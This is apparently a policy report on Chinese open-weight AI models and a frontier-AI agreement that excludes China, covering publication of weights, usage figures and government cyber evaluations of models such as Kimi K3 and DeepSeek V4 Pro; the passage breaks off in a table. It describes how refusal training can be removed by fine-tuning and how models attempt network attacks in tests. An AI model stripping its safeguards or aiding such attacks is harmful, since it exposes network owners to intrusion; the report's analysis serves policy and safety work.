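# Chinese open-weight AI models and the limits of an agreement that leaves China out

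## What does publishing a model's weights change?

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and the public can use it only through a service such as a chat site or a programming interface. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind GPT and Claude, keep their strongest models closed. The best-known Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have regularly published theirs.

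Suppose a group of states agreed on rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, and China did not join. The members could bind companies on their own soil, but they could not stop a company in Beijing or Hangzhou from publishing a capable model's weights online, where users in the member states could download them. Whether such releases would make the agreement ineffective depends partly on who uses the models, how good they are, and how publication affects the developer's control over them.

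### Training, running and altering a model

A model's weights are the parameters that determine its output for a given input, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues explain in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford policy brief. They are stored as a file. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That is a little over half a byte per weight.

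To run a model, a program cuts the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights do not change during this process.

Training is the far more expensive process that sets the weights. The program predicts the next token in a very large body of text, measures how wrong it was, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It then trained separate specialist versions for mathematics, coding, following instructions and acting as an agent, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Finally, it trained a single model to imitate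 all the specialists. Someone who downloads V4-Pro gets the result of all this work and pays only for the computing needed to run it.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. The result is a derivative model. The American legal-software company Harvey made its model Tenet by fine-tuning Kimi K3. Xinhua's *中 오픈웨이트 모델, 글로벌 AI 핵심 기술로 부상* (2026) reports that Tenet completed about twice as many full legal assignments as the original while keeping most of its general legal knowledge. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has good reason to advertise such successes, and its Korean-language report cites no outside check. The same report describes how Cursor, an American coding platform, built its Composer 2 model on the earlier Kimi K2.5, with more pre-training on code followed by large-scale reinforcement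 learning. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing requests.

Alibaba offers its largest Qwen model both as a download and as a paid service. The hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max, accepts images and comes with built-in tools. The downloadable version handles only text and cannot skip its reasoning step, according to the Qwen team's documentation. A download can thus be less capable than the hosted version, and Alibaba directs users who do not want to maintain their own servers to the paid service.

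Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without depending on the company that made it. Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. New customers had to wait. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, most at Moonshot's own price.

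### The controls that publication gives up

A company that serves its own model stands between the user and the model at every request. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, has twice described what this position allows: in a 2025 post, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, and in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

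A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can monitor traffic and notice when somebody is using the model to plan a break-in. Filters, which AISI calls classifiers, screen the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous exchanges even when the model itself would have complied. The developer can also ban accounts or admit only customers whose identity it has checked. When an outsider finds a way around a safeguard, the developer can fix it on the server, and the fix applies to every user's next request. If all else fails, it can withdraw the model.

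AISI judges that a developer permanently loses all of these options once it publishes the weights. Others can copy the files, share them and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. The developer can still apply filters and bans on its own website, but a banned user can switch to a copy.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded. In the autumn of 2026, Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking ability of its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This had no effect on the K3 files that people had been downloading since July. A closed-model company could have moved all its users to the safer model and switched the old one off.

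Some control remains after a model's weights are published. Taking a model off the download sites cannot recall it, but AISI thinks that this still slows the spread, and that a developer can make a dangerous model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Many people also rent access to open-weight models from hosting companies instead of downloading them. A hosting company can monitor use, filter content and ban users just as the original developer could, if it chooses to or the law requires it. This is consistent with AISI's claim that such measures "cannot be universally applied" after publication, which doesn't mean that nobody can apply them.

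Some safeguards remain in a model after its weights are published. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the weights include the results of this refusal training. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights, and considers filtering the training data more promising.

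AISI sees substantial benefits in open weights. A hospital or a ministry can run the model on its own premises without sending data to the provider. Users can adapt the model to a special task, pay only for computing, and rely on it staying the same, because no provider can alter or retire their copy. Researchers outside the big companies can study how the model works, and some of AISI's own safety research needs access to weights. In its 2025 post, AISI also listed greater transparency, a less concentrated market, and testing by many independent people who try to make the model misbehave.

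Several of these benefits exist because the provider has lost control of the model. If no data returns to the provider, it cannot detect misuse, and if it cannot retire the model, it cannot withdraw a dangerous one. The dispute over open weights has been hard to settle with better engineering because a technical measure that let developers switch off copies would also remove much of what makes them attractive to a hospital or a ministry.

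### "Open weight" and "open source"

Press reports often call these models open source, which overstates how open they are. Meinhardt and colleagues treat openness as a gradient, and at the closed end nobody outside the developer can use the model. Many people hold that a truly open-source model must come with its training data and training code, which few developers release. Z.ai, for example, has not disclosed the data and methods specific to its GLM-5.2, according to a summary of the model in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Even the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper acknowledges that "open source" in AI mainly means open weights (*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, People's Daily Online, 2026). This matters to regulators because outsiders can test what a published model does, but without the training data they cannot check what its developer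 left out.

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the weights, and require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices. They don't restrict who can use the model, which country they live in or what they use it for.

Until 2025, licences generally became more permissive. Meinhardt and colleagues contrast the research-only licence on some of Alibaba's 2024 models with the Apache licence on Qwen3 a year later. That trend has since partly reversed for the largest models. Under the licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository, a business that sells access to models and takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both requirements. Alibaba likewise released the small Qwen3.8-27B under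 Apache 2.0 but attached limits to its largest model, according to the headline of eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). Moonshot's conditions protect its revenue. On conduct, the K3 licence requires only that users obey applicable law, and a criminal can download the model without signing anything or showing identification.

### The main Chinese publishers

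DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its R1 model. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, publishes the Qwen models in many sizes. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes GLM. The table lists one leading 2026 release from each.

| Developer | Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Parameters active per token | Licence |
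|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | MIT |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 753 billion | 40 billion | MIT |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Own licence |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 12 August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Own licence |

The dates are when the files appeared on Hugging Face, the American site where most developers post open models. The DeepSeek date comes from NVIDIA's model catalogue, the GLM-5.2 date from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the Kimi K3 date from Willison and the Qwen date from the Qwen team's release log. All four models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network processes each token. That explains the gap between the two parameter columns and makes the models much cheaper to run than their total size suggests.

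The four companies are the most prominent, but Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations publishing powerful models, including Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax. OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also released open-weight models, but members of an agreement could pass laws governing those two companies.

Publication has also become less routine since these four models came out. Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model in the autumn of 2026 without publishing the weights, Ding and Anderson report, and China's commerce ministry has proposed limits on the export of AI with strong attack capabilities. But in early December Alibaba published the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, and MiniMax said it would publish those of its new 2.74-trillion-parameter M4, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips*.

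### The claim under test

In this report, a *regime* is an agreement among a group of states, its members, on rules for frontier AI. Unless otherwise stated, China is not a member. An *access rule* governs who may use a model or a particular capability. For example, Anthropic's own access rule limits its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive security work, and a regime could make such a rule mandatory. A *deployment rule* sets the tests, safeguards and conditions that a developer must meet before and during a model's release, such as an examination by a government institute before launch or continuous monitoring afterwards.

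Both kinds of rule normally work through the developer, because the developer controls the service. This does not work for a Chinese open-weight release, because the developer is outside the members' jurisdiction and, after publication, even a cooperative developer could not enforce the rule on copies. A closed Chinese model would raise only the jurisdiction problem, and members could at least try to block the service at the border.

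Government testing alone does not stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. American and British evaluators jointly assessed Kimi K3's ability to attack computer networks, and Moonshot released the weights afterwards, according to TechInformed. The evaluators learned something useful, but a rule needs someone with the power to block a release.

From here the argument runs that Chinese releases would empty the regime's access and deployment rules. It rests on four premises:

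1. Chinese open-weight models are close enough to the frontier to matter.
2. People everywhere use them.
3. Their safeguards do not hold once the weights are public.
4. Member states have no lever over the copies.

How much each premise matters depends on the rule. Wide use of Chinese models matters a great deal for a rule that sets standards for ordinary commerce, because firms could avoid the standard by choosing a Chinese model. It matters much less for a rule meant to keep attack tools from criminals, because a few capable users would be enough to defeat that rule. AISI values even a lag of several months behind the frontier because it gives defenders time to prepare, so a rule that held only until the next Chinese release could still be worth having. If a model's refusals or gaps in knowledge survived tampering, it would matter less who held a copy. The claim that members of the agreement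 have no leverage is plausible for a file on a private computer, but much less so for a hosting company with an office, customers and a bank account in a member state.

Each premise rests on different evidence and gets its own test, beginning with how many people use the models and where.

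## How widely are Chinese open-weight models used?

No registry records who runs an open-weight model, so researchers estimate use from public data. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) combines Hugging Face download counts, labels showing which model each derivative started from, and the volume of text passing through OpenRouter. By early 2026, Chinese models led on all three measures. Lambert runs the ATOM Project, which campaigns for more investment in American open models, and a large Chinese lead helps its case. But Hugging Face publishes its download counts, so others can check the main result.

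### How the ATOM Report counts

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT appeared. They leave out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. Each model counts towards the country where its developer is headquartered. Hugging Face supplied the download data from November 2023 to July 2025, and Lambert and Brand have collected download totals daily since then.

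Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million, about four-fifths of the Chinese total. That was almost twice the 476 million of Meta's Llama, the leading American family.

Lambert and Brand changed their method at about the time Chinese models overtook American ones. They removed abnormal spikes from the download figures up to July 2025 but not from later figures, so automated traffic may inflate the growth since then. They treated American models the same way, and a gap of more than 400 million downloads is probably too large for the change to explain, but the exact speed at which the lead grew is less certain.

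A developer who uploads a derivative model to Hugging Face can label it with the model it came from. Lambert and Brand count these labels, ignoring derivatives with five downloads or fewer and files that only repackage a model for use on personal computers. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Qwen alone was the base for 69% of all new derivatives that month.

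OpenRouter's data measure usage in tokens, the units of text a model processes. In Lambert and Brand's figures for the ten most-used open models each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the fourteen months to January 2026, when DeepSeek had 31% and the phone maker Xiaomi 27%. Xiaomi reached that share within about a month of releasing its MiMo-V2-Flash model, so a single month's ranking can mislead.

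### Why other counts give different shares

Other published shares for China are much lower. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face and found that China led by just over one percentage point. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) put the Chinese share at 41%, which daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* compares with an American share of 36.5%. The table compares these figures with Lambert and Brand's, recalculated from their totals to cover a single year.

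| Count | Models covered | Period | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | All types, under a year old | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Models on its site | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | March 2025 to March 2026 | 62% | 32% |

Much of the difference probably comes from who gets credit for a download. The 17.1% from Longpre and colleagues comes from a ranking that credits each download to whoever uploaded the file. Unaffiliated individuals have 33.8% of the downloads in that ranking, and international online groups have another 23.8%. The account lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models, has 16.4% alone. When it uploads a compressed copy of a Qwen model, downloads of that copy do not count as Chinese. Longpre and colleagues also include image,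 speech and video models.

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported very different numbers from the same project: 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States among popular new models. Individuals and international groups together account for only 21%, which suggests that most of the credit for repackaged models went to the original developers.

The estimates also differ in timing. The period that Longpre and colleagues studied ended just after Chinese models pulled ahead, so it misses most of the surge. Hugging Face's 41% and Lambert and Brand's 62% cover almost the same months, so the gap between them must come from which models each one counts. Lambert and Brand count only language models from established developers, which is where Qwen is strongest.

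### What a download count measures and misses

Hugging Face counts a download when a computer requests certain files belonging to a model, according to Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*. One person can therefore produce many downloads. Programmers often set up software to fetch a model and test their code every time they change it, which adds to the count without anyone using the model.

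The effect can be very large. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which programs use to compare sentences, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of Hugging Face's summer report. Lambert and Brand counted fewer downloads for all Chinese language models over more than two years. To limit the problem, Longpre and colleagues use data that include at most one download of each model per user per day, and they ignore models more than a year old.

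Other practices make the count too low. A company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and let thousands of employees use it, and Hugging Face will have recorded one download. Cloud providers also keep their own copies for customers. The count also excludes downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these gaps but say that every other measure of use they found follows the same trend. That supports the ranking of countries and developers, but it gives little indication of how many people use the models.

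### Counts from the second half of 2026

In August 2026, Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion Qwen downloads and over 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 and 151,448 derivatives. Google's models had 418 million downloads that year, and Meta's had 227 million.

*Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, attributes the difference in downloads to other platforms such as ModelScope. It also treats the 3 billion as a cumulative total, whereas Rai reports it as six months of downloads. Even on Hugging Face's lower figure, Qwen had almost five times Google's downloads.

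Hugging Face hosted more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's autumn report. China's industry ministry claims that Chinese open models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times in total by July 2026, and Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* repeats the figure. The ministry's total presumably includes downloads from Chinese sites, and it would be hard for outsiders to check.

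OpenRouter's traffic has moved even further towards Chinese models. In the week of 19 to 25 October 2026, they processed 93.5 trillion of the marketplace's 188 trillion tokens (about half), while American models processed 22.5 trillion (12%), according to *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. These figures cover only OpenRouter, although the newspaper calls them "global usage".

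Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it, arguing that the marketplace has a limited set of users and that its figures lean towards models customers cannot easily buy elsewhere. A company that sends all its work directly to OpenAI or Anthropic does not appear in the data. Price also affects the rankings, since the third-placed model in that October week was a free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

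The share depends just as much on which models the total includes. Chinese models had only 6 to 13% of use on OpenRouter in February 2026, according to CNBC figures in Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. Lambert and Brand put the share at 72.7% a month earlier, but their figure excludes closed models such as GPT and Claude, which still took much of OpenRouter's traffic at the time.

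### Most downloads are of small models

Frontier rules apply to the most capable models, and the leading Chinese ones have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. But about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. If that share holds across their total of 2.04 billion downloads, about 1.5 billion were of these small models and about 500 million were of larger ones.

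In their list of the most popular models in each size class, from 23 May 2026, the top ten models with more than 250 billion parameters had about 119 million downloads in total. Eight of the ten were Chinese and accounted for about 95 million of those downloads, led by DeepSeek-R1 with 24.8 million. Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a Chinese model with about 2 billion parameters that can read images, had 207 million on its own. Large models therefore make up roughly a tenth of Chinese downloads.

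Hugging Face's summer report shows a similar pattern for models of every kind. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion account for 1%, according to The AI Wire. Small models are cheaper to run and easier to build into other software, and few people own the hardware that the largest ones need.

Raw download counts will always favour small models, so Lambert and Brand also calculate a relative adoption metric. It divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. A score above 1 means the model had more downloads than that benchmark.

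Some American models do very well on this measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1 throughout the period Lambert and Brand monitored. American models don't have a general advantage, though, because GLM-5 scored 20 after a month and Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after three months. DeepSeek V3.2 started slowly, but by 23 May it had 16 million downloads, the fourth-highest total in its size class.

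Among the largest models, Chinese developers matter more than download figures suggest, because others build on their work. The AI Wire reports that in almost every month of 2026, the largest new Chinese open-weight model was bigger than the largest new American one, and that most American releases above 100 billion parameters start from a Chinese model.

### Researchers, countries and firms

Researchers name the models they use in scientific papers, so papers provide a check on usage that does not depend on downloads. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and used trained text classifiers to keep only those whose authors had worked with a model, not just mentioned one. This left about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

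Dunivin treats papers that use a single model family separately, since the researchers had to choose one. GPT models appeared in 81% of these papers in 2023 and 44% in the first half of 2026, when Qwen had reached 22%. In papers that compare several families, Qwen appeared in 62% and GPT in 65%. Comparison papers tend to include any well-known model, so the 22% is better evidence of what researchers prefer.

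Much of the rise comes from China. Among papers that used a single model family, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of those with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China, after adjusting for date and field. The second figure was 0.3% in 2023, so researchers elsewhere have taken up the models too. These estimates rest on incomplete records, because Dunivin could establish an author's country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone.

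South Korea has the clearest national figures. The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea examined 1,845 models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, and found that 49.3% were built on a Chinese model, 35.9% on an American one and 14.9% on a Korean one. The Korea Times' *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (2026) puts the Chinese share at 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025. The headline refers to services, but the think tank counted published models, which may never become services. An industry official told the newspaper that the adoption of Chinese models reflects "lightweight experiments and day-to-day development work".

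Japan and Singapore, both plausible members of an agreement without China, have funded models built on Chinese weights. Japan's Geniac programme helped fund Rakuten AI 3.0, the country's largest model when it came out in March 2026, and people who inspected its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Another Geniac-funded model, from the company Abeja, is built on Qwen, as is Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes all three cases.

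There is less evidence about firms, and it consists mostly of individual cases. Besides Harvey and Cursor, another case is Manus, an agent company that runs on Chinese open-weight models and that Meta acquired, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Open models handled almost a third of AI requests on the American hosting platform Vercel in June 2026, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, but that share includes American and European models.

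In a survey of 102 small and medium-sized Korean companies, 80.2% named possible data leaks as a concern about Chinese models. This concern applies more to Chinese-hosted services than to weights running on a company's own servers.

Chinese sites received 2 to 3% of visits to large language model websites in 2024 and as much as 13% in February 2025, just after DeepSeek's breakthrough, according to a study described by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026). These visits reflect the general public's use of the developers' own chatbots, not use of downloaded weights.

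### Popularity and dangerous capability

The billion-download totals are mostly irrelevant to a rule meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals. A 2-billion-parameter model that reads images accounts for hundreds of millions of the Chinese downloads but would do very little to help anyone break into a network. Downloads of the largest models are more relevant, and even a modest number is more than enough to undermine such a rule. If one in a thousand of DeepSeek-R1's 24.8 million downloads had led to a lasting private copy, there would be about 25,000 such copies. That fraction is illustrative, and nobody knows the real one.

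A model with few users can still be misused. GLM 4.7 was adopted slowly at first, but an attacker could download its weights from the day of release. Download counts also don't measure what a model is used for, so they can't separate attackers from defenders. The AI Wire reports that when Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its own systems in 2026, the closed frontier models it tried declined to analyse the captured attack code, so its staff ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines.

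Because Chinese weights are so widely used, rules on ordinary commerce would cause problems inside the member states. If half of the new models from Korean developers start from Chinese weights, a Korean government that joined a regime and restricted those weights would be restricting its own country's companies. It would also have to find out which products contained them. A rule based only on the publisher's nationality would have allowed Rakuten's model, which used Chinese weights but carried a Japanese company's name and had Japanese public funding.

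## How far behind the strongest closed models are they?

Most downloads are of small models that would help an attacker very little, so any threat to an agreement without China comes mainly from the largest Chinese models and depends on how closely they follow the best closed ones. Evaluators usually measure this gap as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. They give open and closed models the same tasks, find the closed model whose results the open one matches, and subtract the release dates. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so if the two perform alike, GLM-5.2 is about four months behind.

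The lag depends on the tasks tested. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the weeks after its release. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about four months behind on hacking tasks, where it performed like Opus 4.6, and about six months behind overall, where its capability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

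Easy tasks can hide a lag completely. Anthropic later explained that when it finished its Claude Mythos Preview model in the spring of 2026, no public benchmark was hard enough to measure how well the model built exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw in a program to break into a computer. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, also concluded that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploit building, and that the jump did not show at first on benchmarks that earlier models had nearly maxed out. An open model that scored 95% on such a benchmark would have looked level with Mythos Preview while being far behind it at building exploits.

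The measured lag also depends on which date is used. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The second date is the relevant one for rules about downloadable models. *On Kimi K3* (thezvi) points out that Chinese developers look one day further behind on every day without a new model, then seem to catch up all at once when they publish one. A lag measured at release is therefore the shortest it will be until the next release.

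### AISI's study of hacking ability

In July 2026 AISI released its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed models on cyber capability. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each a candidate for the strongest open-weight hacking model when it came out.

The first test had 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what compiled software does, attacking a website or breaking encryption. AISI graded the tasks by the human experience they usually require. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

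GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark read that result less generously in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, placing V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. That would put V4 Pro more than five months behind.

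AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with those of older models. To check whether the token limit had distorted the outcome, it also tested the models on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task. The open models still matched the same closed ones.

The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who is already inside must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

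On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier of hacking ability. AISI's headline estimate is a lag of 4 to 7 months for both models, but V4 Pro's result on this test suggests a lag of more than seven months.

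AISI gives the simulated network less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few such simulations. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The network also has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

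AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Outsiders can't examine the details because the evaluations were internal. The lag has probably shrunk since then, but the amount is uncertain because the new range overlaps the old one at the edge and rests on two models.

### Kimi K3 against the leading American models

AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published the model's weights. They ran only a selection of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3 at the time (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

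One was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws, all from after 2023, in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into an exploit in stages. It first reaches the faulty code and crashes the program, then gains the ability to read and write the program's memory, then takes control of which instructions run next, and finally runs code of its own choosing. Only the last stage, called arbitrary code execution, is a full exploit that lets an attacker take over the target.

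The exact scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and the other figures come from the assessment.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits in 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 (average) |
| Steps completed of 32 in The Last Ones (average) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives partial credit for intermediate stages, so K3 scored 32.2% without producing a full exploit. The second row matters more to an attacker than the first, because a model that can crash Chrome but not take it over still leaves the hardest part of the work to a human.

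K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had done this before, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten. On average, K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released only a month earlier. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

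The evaluators switched off the American models' service-level safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, so the gap in what ordinary users can get from the two groups is smaller than the table suggests. UK AISI and CAISI also give K3's overall cyber score a wider margin of error than other models' scores because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

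The two institutes did not convert the gap into months. thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the strongest closed models in general capability, with a median guess of six. That judgement relied on published scores and early user reports, when few people had been able to try the model.

### CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months in its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields. The table shows V4 Pro's scores alongside those of Opus 4.6, released two months before V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison.

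| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
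| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI combines such scores with a method from educational testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts the capabilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

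On that scale GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and V4 Pro has 800. If Opus 4.6 solves a task half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 would solve it in about 82% of attempts and V4 Pro in about 24%. CAISI plots the scores of 35 models against their release dates and fits one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The Chinese line is roughly eight months behind. V4 Pro also performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

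On six of the nine benchmarks, V4 Pro is within five points of Opus 4.6 and ahead on about half of them. Those six alone would suggest a lag of about two months. On the other three (CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), it trails by 14 to 17 points. CAISI weights the five fields equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, so those three tests carry half the total weight of the nine. Different but equally reasonable weights would give a different lag.

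The hacking score, a fifth of the evidence, is also partly an extrapolation, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the challenges and used its statistical model to estimate the rest. The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, although V4 Pro's results in mathematics and hacking suggest otherwise. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent software and fixed token budgets, which is fair but may not show what a model can do with tools built around it. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for such reasons.

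CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in showing an American lead. But it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and AISI found that V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated network, which is at least consistent with a long lag.

Other estimates of the gap in general capability are shorter. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts open models about four months behind the frontier, and Hugging Face's autumn report put them two to five months behind. Epoch also publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks, and thezvi noted that K3's preliminary, unofficial score on it fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. K3 therefore matched the earlier pace of Chinese progress but did not exceed it.

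### Why the estimates differ

Two models have enough independent tests to show how much the lag varies with the method.

| Open model | Evaluator and tasks | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, benchmarks it selected | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
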